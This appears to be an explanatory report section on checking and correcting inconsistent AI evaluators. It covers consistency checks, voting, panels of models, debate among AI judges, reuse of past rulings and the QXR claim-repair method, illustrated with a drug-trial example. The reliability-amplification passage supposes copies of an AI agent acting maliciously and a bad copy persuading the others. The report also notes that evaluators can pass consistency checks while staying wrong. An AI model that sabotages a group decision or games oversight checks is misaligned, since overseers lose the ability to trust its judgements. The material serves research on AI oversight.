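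Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, used consistency to predict which of a panel's verdicts were wrong. They measured how evenly divided the panel was, how well each model's answer fitted what the others' answers predicted, and how much the answers depended on details such as the order of the options. They turned each measure into a percentile, *z*, and combined them:

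risk = 1 − ((1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃))^(1/3)

One high percentile raises the risk score more than it would raise an average. For example, percentiles of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 give a risk of 0.71, whereas their average is 0.63. On multiple-choice exam questions, the majority vote of 17 models was wrong 23% of the time overall, but only 6% of the time on the half of the items with the lowest risk. For preferences between chatbot answers, the error rate was 34% overall and 20% on the lowest-risk half. The checks mostly missed the errors that remained in these low-risk halves, which can happen when a panel's members share a bias.

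### What a passed or failed check proves

The main objection to these checks is that an evaluator can pass them all and still be wrong. By de Finetti's theorem, if an evaluator's probabilities pass every possible check, they fit some coherent set of beliefs. But as Andrews points out, those beliefs could be terrible. An evaluator who gives a dangerous drug a 99% chance of being safe and a 1% chance of being unsafe passes the negation check. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster could pass the negation and rewording checks by answering 50% to every question.

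Training evaluators to pass the checks could make this worse, because it would reward any habit that keeps answers consistent, including a false rule of thumb. Small experiments already show that consistency can improve without accuracy. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent with each other. The forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

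Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering. The share of cases where its probabilities for a question and its opposite summed to more than 0.2 above or below 1 fell from 11% to 3%. But the share of cases where its answers differed widely between rewordings of the same question rose from 13% to 17%. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that improving results on one check doesn't improve them on the others.

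A failed check still proves at least one error, however developers trained the evaluator. In another of Fluri and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it denied bail, but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Lawyers might disagree about whether a given suspect deserves bail, but no sensible standard supports both decisions. A failed check proves an error only if the questions are related in the way the overseer thinks and the evaluator had the same evidence for both, apart from any deliberate change such as the worse record.

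Passing a check is more informative if the evaluator couldn't have prepared for it. Paleka and colleagues suggest training a second model to invent checks that the evaluator is likely to fail. Searching for weak points can be much more effective than testing at random. In the chess experiments, a search for positions likely to cause conflicts found up to nine times as many large conflicts as random sampling did.

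## Ways to correct inconsistent judgements

A failed check proves that at least one judgement is wrong, but usually doesn't show which one. The overseer can collect more judgements, clarify the questions, reuse earlier answers, change how much each judgement counts, retrain the evaluator or drop some of the conflicting claims. Any of these can make the judgements consistent without making them correct.

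### Repeating the vote

Taking the majority of repeated judgements makes an evaluator's answers to the same question more consistent from one occasion to the next. A majority of three needs the third judgement only when the first two differ. If evaluators are right 95% of the time and err independently, this happens 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the time. Stopping when the first two agree therefore reduces the number of judgements for the nine-leaf tree from 27 to an average of about 19, without changing the results.

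Norman and colleagues showed that repeating an identical request can't remove the effect of answer order. Repetition can't remove the effect of wording either. Yagubyan asked ten of the questions in two wordings with the same meaning, 20 times each, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. An overseer who can collect several votes should therefore vary the wording and the answer order between them.

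In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed a more ambitious kind of vote, called reliability amplification, for systems that combine many copies of a weak AI agent into a stronger one. Combining copies makes failures more likely. If a decision depends on ten judgements and each has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, the decision goes wrong almost 10% of the time. In Christiano's procedure, three copies discuss a question and each proposes an answer. Each copy then approves the proposals it finds acceptable, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals.

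Suppose each of three copies has a 1% chance of acting maliciously, independently of the others. Two or more will act maliciously at the same time only 0.03% of the time. Exactly one will do so 2.9% of the time, and the outcome then depends on whether the two good copies recognise the bad proposal. If they do no better than chance, the bad proposal is chosen a third of the time and the overall failure rate is still about 1%. If they choose it only one time in ten, the failure rate falls to about 0.3%.

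The starting failure rate also matters. In the best case, two good copies always stop a bad one, so a failure rate of 1% falls to 0.03%. Combining ten such decisions raises it to 0.3%, which is still an improvement. If the starting rate is 5%, the same two steps raise it to about 7%.

Simply counting votes wouldn't be enough, because a question may have many good answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random, three copies will nearly always give three different answers. Tasks with several steps are harder still, because once the group follows one copy's plan, the others must understand it well enough to continue if that copy fails. Discussion also leaves each copy less time for the question, and a bad copy that is much more capable than the others may persuade them.

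A commenter pointed out that the procedure assumes a small chance of failure on every question. On questions that an evaluator usually gets wrong, voting lowers accuracy. If each of three independent votes is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time.

### Panels of different models

A majority vote among different models resolves inconsistency between evaluators and removes some of the errors they don't share. This helps more when the overseer doesn't know which model is best. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a panel of models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for its average member. But the best member scored 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. To find the best member, an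 overseer needs a set of questions with known answers.

More elaborate ways of counting the votes, such as weighting each model by its accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved, even when the researchers used the correct answers to set the weights. Five models provided 90% as much independent information as all nine, so the other four added little for their cost.

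Majority voting is also a poor way to search for flaws. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), panels of models looked for faulty steps in AI reasoning, and different models often flagged different steps. Majority voting therefore found only 38% to 63% of the faulty steps, although 86% to 93% of the steps it flagged were faulty. Most of the benefit of having a panel came from accepting every flaw that any model reported. If only one of five evaluators notices that patients with liver problems left the drug trial early, a majority vote discards the finding. A better approach is to have another evaluator check it, as Nie and colleagues did with alleged errors in proofs.

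### Letting evaluators discuss their disagreement

Evaluators can also discuss a disagreement before they settle it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using judges who had read debates about little-known scientific developments. They instructed about half of the AI judges to believe something false about the topic, so average accuracy started near 50%. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Even when two of the three had started with the true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Panels that voted without discussion reached 53.8% accuracy.

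The judges tended to conform. When a panel had to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority. When the panel didn't have to agree, minority judges who were right gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. Mixed panels of seven judges, drawn from five models, did better. Their minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and adopted one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Discussion had almost no effect on the accuracy of human judges, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

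*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports a better result. Groups of three AI reviewers rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and the ratings they agreed on were slightly closer to the human experts' verdicts than the average of their first ratings. Carro and colleagues had planted false beliefs in their judges, which may have made those beliefs unusually hard to correct. However, the AI reviewers' later individual ratings exactly matched the agreed rating for 82 of the 100 papers, so they no longer provided independent information.

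Discussion should help most when evaluators have different evidence. If one evaluator has read an appendix that links a trial's dropouts to side effects, showing it to the others may resolve the disagreement. If they have the same evidence but apply different standards, a consensus may only mean that someone gave in. Recording each evaluator's vote before the discussion preserves a record of the original disagreement.

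### Sharing a definition

Evaluators may disagree because the question is vague. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) compare this with the interpretation of laws. A rule such as "minimise harm" might cover only physical harm, or also harm to someone's feelings or reputation. They tested two remedies on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. In the first, they rewrote ambiguous rules to reduce disagreement among a panel of interpreters. In the second, they gave the interpreters principles for reading the rules, like those courts use for statutes. Both significantly reduced disagreement.

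Entropy, a measure of disagreement, is 1 bit when a panel splits evenly between two answers, 0.47 bits when it splits nine to one, and 0 when it is unanimous. To reduce disagreement about a drug trial, an overseer could replace "Are the dropouts adequately handled?" with "Does the report give a reason for every patient who left?" Writing such a definition takes work once and adds no judgements later. But low entropy shows only that the panel agrees. A rule that losing fewer than 15% of patients is harmless would also produce low entropy, even where the rule is wrong. Lawmakers sometimes keep a standard broad because they can't foresee every case, and they rely on courts to correct bad readings. A tree of questions with fixed definitions also needs someone who can revise them.

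### Reusing an earlier ruling

A system can prevent inconsistency between paths by settling a shared question once and using the answer everywhere. In the drug trial, the benefit evaluator assumed that patients left for reasons unrelated to the drug, while the safety evaluator concluded that they left because of side effects. Another evaluator could first read the whole report, including the appendix, and determine that six of the 12 patients left the drug group because of liver problems. The benefit and safety evaluators would then both use this finding, which would remove the contradiction.

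If the evaluator instead rules that nobody left because of the drug, the same mistake enters both branches. Suppose evaluators get this question wrong 10% of the time, independently of each other:

| | Separate judgements | One shared ruling |
|---|---|---|
| **Both branches have the right answer** | 81% | 90% |
| **The branches contradict each other** | 18% | 0% |
| **Both branches have the wrong answer** | 1% | 10% |

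If the drug is dangerous and a right answer in either branch is enough to reject it, sharing the ruling raises the chance of a wrong approval from 1% to 10%. It also removes the contradictions that might have warned the overseer. If the drug is safe and a mistake in either branch is enough to reject it, sharing the ruling lowers the chance of a wrong rejection from 19% to 10%.

Sharing one ruling between branches takes fewer judgements than ruling separately in each, so the system can spend some of the difference on making the shared ruling more reliable. Suppose ten branches need the same fact and each evaluator is wrong 10% of the time. A majority vote of three independent evaluators takes three judgements instead of ten and is wrong 2.8% of the time. The system should also record which branches used the ruling, so that it can re-evaluate those branches if someone overturns it.

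Showing evaluators earlier rulings on similar passages is riskier than copying a ruling on the same question. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, studied borderline refund, warranty and insurance requests. In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six attempts when it saw no past cases. When shown three similar cases, it never approved the refund if they were marked "deny" and always approved it if they were marked "approve".

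Across 65 requests, changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. Three of the six Claude and GPT models also followed the recorded decisions, but the largest, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not. Warning DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points. In another test, a keyword search picked the past cases from a store. Reversing every stored decision moved DeepSeek's own decisions 24.9 points towards the reversed ones.

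The facts of past cases influenced even the models that didn't follow the recorded decisions. Without the decisions, all six Claude and GPT models approved requests 13 to 41 points less often when shown cases that deserved approval than when shown cases that deserved denial. This may be because a borderline request looks weak beside a strong one. Correctly labelled past cases also reduced Claude Opus 5.5's agreement with human annotators by 19.7 points and GPT-6.1 Sol's by 15.4. The researchers chose these requests because DeepSeek found them difficult, so the effects may be smaller on clearer cases. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI evaluators that work in several steps, describes a system whose memory of earlier findings brought limited benefit and may have spread errors.

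### Giving uncertain leaves less weight

When leaf judgements count towards an average, a system can reduce the influence of those likely to flip. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* proposes a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique. The evaluator answers six versions of each leaf question, worded differently but with the same meaning. The method then compares the disagreement among the six answers with a record of about 2,000 earlier judgements whose correct answers are known.

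For each judgement in the record, the method calculates

discrepancy = |share of "pass" answers − correct answer|

where the correct answer is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For a new leaf, the majority answer takes the place of the correct one. The leaf's weight is then

weight = (1 + number of recorded judgements with at least this discrepancy) / (1 + number of recorded judgements)

and the method scales the weights so that they add up to 1. Here is an example with three leaves and invented counts from a record of 2,000:

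| Leaf | "Pass" answers | Majority | Discrepancy | Recorded judgements with at least this discrepancy | Weight | Scaled weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6 of 6 | Pass | 0 | 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| **2** | 5 of 6 | Pass | 0.17 | 600 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| **3** | 2 of 6 | Fail | 0.33 | 300 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

With equal weights the score would be 0.67. With these weights it is 0.90, because the evaluator was unsure about the one failure.

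The researchers used the method to pick the better of two responses, with three models on five benchmarks. It was more accurate than equal weighting in all 15 comparisons, by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points. The quality of the criteria mattered more than the weighting. On one benchmark, the method was right about 80% to 82% of the time with criteria that people checked, but 52% to 57% of the time with criteria that a model wrote.

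The method guarantees that the chance that a judgement is correct but gets an unscaled weight of α or less is at most α. This holds only if the recorded judgements are representative of the new ones. The guarantee doesn't limit how often wrong judgements get high weights. For example, an evaluator who gives the same wrong answer to all six wordings always gets an unscaled weight of 1, because their discrepancy is 0 and no recorded judgement has a lower one.

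Lower weights are unsuitable for critical items. If an evaluator is unsure whether the drug damages the liver, that is a reason to investigate, and giving the leaf less weight could hide the danger.

### Training evaluators to be consistent

Developers can instead train the evaluator itself, which takes more work at the start but adds no judgements later. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three stages. It first learned to apply explicit criteria. It then learned from pairs of good and bad judgements to ignore the order, length and formatting of answers. Finally, it received rewards when the scores it gave to separate answers matched its choice between them. An evaluator fails this last test if, for example, it scores one report 8 and another 7 but chooses the second in a direct comparison.

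On a test set with human labels, the model's agreement with people rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the final stage, which rewarded consistency, it reached 74.5%, so those rewards seem to have added about 2 percentage points. This is some evidence that the model didn't merely learn to repeat its mistakes. But the training also relied on examples of good judgements, so the result doesn't show what rewards for consistency would do alone.

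### Finding and removing a conflict with QXR

None of these remedies directly addresses joint inconsistency, where each claim may be plausible but they can't all be true. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) introduces a method for this called QXR (Query-eXplain-and-Repair). It looks for the conflict and tries to restore consistency while keeping as many claims as possible.

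Earlier systems recorded which claims constrained each other, then used a solver to find a consistent set. BeliefBank (2021) relied on hand-written rules. ConCoRD (2022) used a model that compared claims in pairs, which can't detect a conflict that appears only when three claims are considered together. QXR instead uses a language model to judge whether a whole set of claims can be true together.

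QXR searches for a minimal conflicting set, which is a set of claims that can't all be true but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. Suppose evaluators have accepted six claims about the drug trial:

1. The drug group had 100 patients.
2. Twelve patients left the drug group before the end.
3. The placebo group had 100 patients.
4. Ninety-two patients in the drug group completed the trial.
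5. Each patient took one tablet a day.
6. The trial lasted a year.

Claims 1, 2 and 4 form a minimal conflicting set, because 100 − 12 is 88, not 92. Checking the first three claims separately from the last three misses this conflict, because each half is consistent. One evaluator sees that 12 of 100 patients left, and another sees that 92 finished.

QXR avoids this by keeping one half as background while it searches the other. It uses an existing algorithm called QuickXplain, which would proceed as follows:

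| Claims checked together | Consistent? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | No | The set contains a conflict. |
| 4, 5, 6 | Yes | The conflict needs something from the first half. |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Yes | It needs claim 1. |
| 1, 4, 5, 6 | Yes | It also needs claim 2 or claim 3. |
| 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Yes | It needs claim 2. |
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | No | It doesn't need claim 3. |
| 1, 2 | Yes | It needs something from the second half. |
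| 1, 2, 5, 6 | Yes | It needs claim 4. |
| 1, 2, 4 | No | It doesn't need claim 5 or claim 6. |

The algorithm keeps the second half as background while it searches the first. Once it has reduced the first half to claims 1 and 2, it keeps those as background and searches the second half. The number of checks grows roughly in proportion to *k* × log *N*, where *k* is the size of the conflict and *N* is the number of claims. Comparing every pair among 100 claims would take 4,950 checks.

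Removing any one of claims 1, 2 and 4 resolves this conflict. The choice matters when conflicts overlap. If claim 5 said instead that only eight patients left the drug group, claims 2 and 5 would also conflict, and removing claim 2 would resolve both conflicts.

Finding the smallest possible set of claims to remove can take too long, so QXR repeatedly removes the claim that appears in the most known conflicts until none of those conflicts are left. With *m* known conflicts, this removes at most 1 + ln *m* times as many claims as necessary. QXR then checks the remaining claims for further conflicts. In the experiments, however, it treated all the claims as one group and looked for one conflict at a time. If it found the conflict between claims 2 and 5 first and removed claim 5, it would have to remove a second claim to resolve the other conflict.

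### How well QXR works

He and colleagues tested QXR on sets of about 30 claims. They compared it with direct judging, where the same model sees all the claims once and returns the largest consistent set it can find. Recall here is the share of the claims worth keeping that a method keeps, and precision is the share of the kept claims that were worth keeping. These are some of the results:

| Dataset and model | Recall: direct | Recall: QXR | Precision: direct | Precision: QXR | F1: direct | F1: QXR |
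|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VitaminC, Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0.617 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.762 | 0.966 |
| **VitaminC, Claude Opus 4.6** | 0.574 | 0.968 | 0.654 | 0.985 | 0.611 | 0.976 |
| **FEVER, Claude Opus 4.6** | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.995 | 0.971 | 0.989 | 0.964 |
| **RAMDocs, Qwen2.5 32B** | 0.839 | 0.998 | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.845 | 0.920 |
| **RAMDocs, Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.962 | 0.887 | 0.882 | 0.870 |

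Direct judging often removed far too many claims. On VitaminC, a dataset built from small edits to Wikipedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed more than a third of the claims worth keeping, while QXR removed only 4%. Asking the model to reason step by step or giving it worked examples didn't solve the problem.

QXR had a higher F1 than direct judging in 17 of 19 comparisons. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset where direct judging was already almost perfect, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on RAMDocs, which consists of search results that support conflicting answers. On RAMDocs, QXR with Sonnet 4.5 kept more of the good claims but also more of the bad ones. An overseer who worries more about missing a contradiction than losing a good claim might prefer direct judging there, since its precision was 0.962, compared with 0.887 for QXR.

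Every conflict the researchers inserted in the VitaminC test was between two claims, so the results provide little evidence about conflicts like the one among claims 1, 2 and 4. Comparing every pair of claims could also have found the inserted conflicts, although it would have taken hundreds of checks. The scoring accepted any smallest removal that restored consistency, even if it removed the true claim in a conflicting pair and kept the false one. The figures therefore measure how well QXR restores consistency, not how often it keeps the true claim.

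QXR also depends on the model that does the checking. In the experiments, the model answered each check only once, so a single false alarm could remove a good claim.

### When to report a contradiction

He and colleagues warn that removing claims automatically may suppress valid or minority evidence. In the version of the example with two conflicts, the smallest repair removes claim 2, that 12 patients left. But claim 2 might come from the patients' own records, while claim 4 (92 finished) and claim 5 (eight left) both come from one faulty summary table. The repair would then delete the true claim and keep two false ones, which look like separate evidence against claim 2 but repeat the same mistake.

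One proposed extension assigns a penalty for removing each claim and looks for the repair with the lowest total penalty. If the penalty is 3 for claim 2, because patient records are reliable, and 1 each for claims 4 and 5, the method removes claims 4 and 5 for a total of 2. He and colleagues didn't test this version, and someone would have to know which sources deserve more trust to set the penalties.

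An overseer can also use QXR only to list conflicts, without repairing them. This is better when the sources disagree or when evaluators apply different but defensible standards, because deleting one side would make the record look more certain than the evidence is.

Reporting every contradiction would take up much of the time that recursive oversight is meant to save. One way to choose which to report is to work out the verdict under each possible repair and report the conflict only if the verdicts differ. In the original six claims, claims 1, 2 and 4 conflict. With 12 dropouts in each group, the drug failed the extreme-case test, 60% against 65%. If only eight patients left the drug group, up to four more could have improved, raising the drug's figure to at most 64%. If the group had 104 patients, the figure is at most 64 out of 104, or 62%. The drug fails the test under every repair, so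 the benefit branch can continue with a note about the discrepancy.

The safety branch can't, because the report may have counted four patients as finishing when they had actually left with liver problems. Someone has to look up what happened to them.
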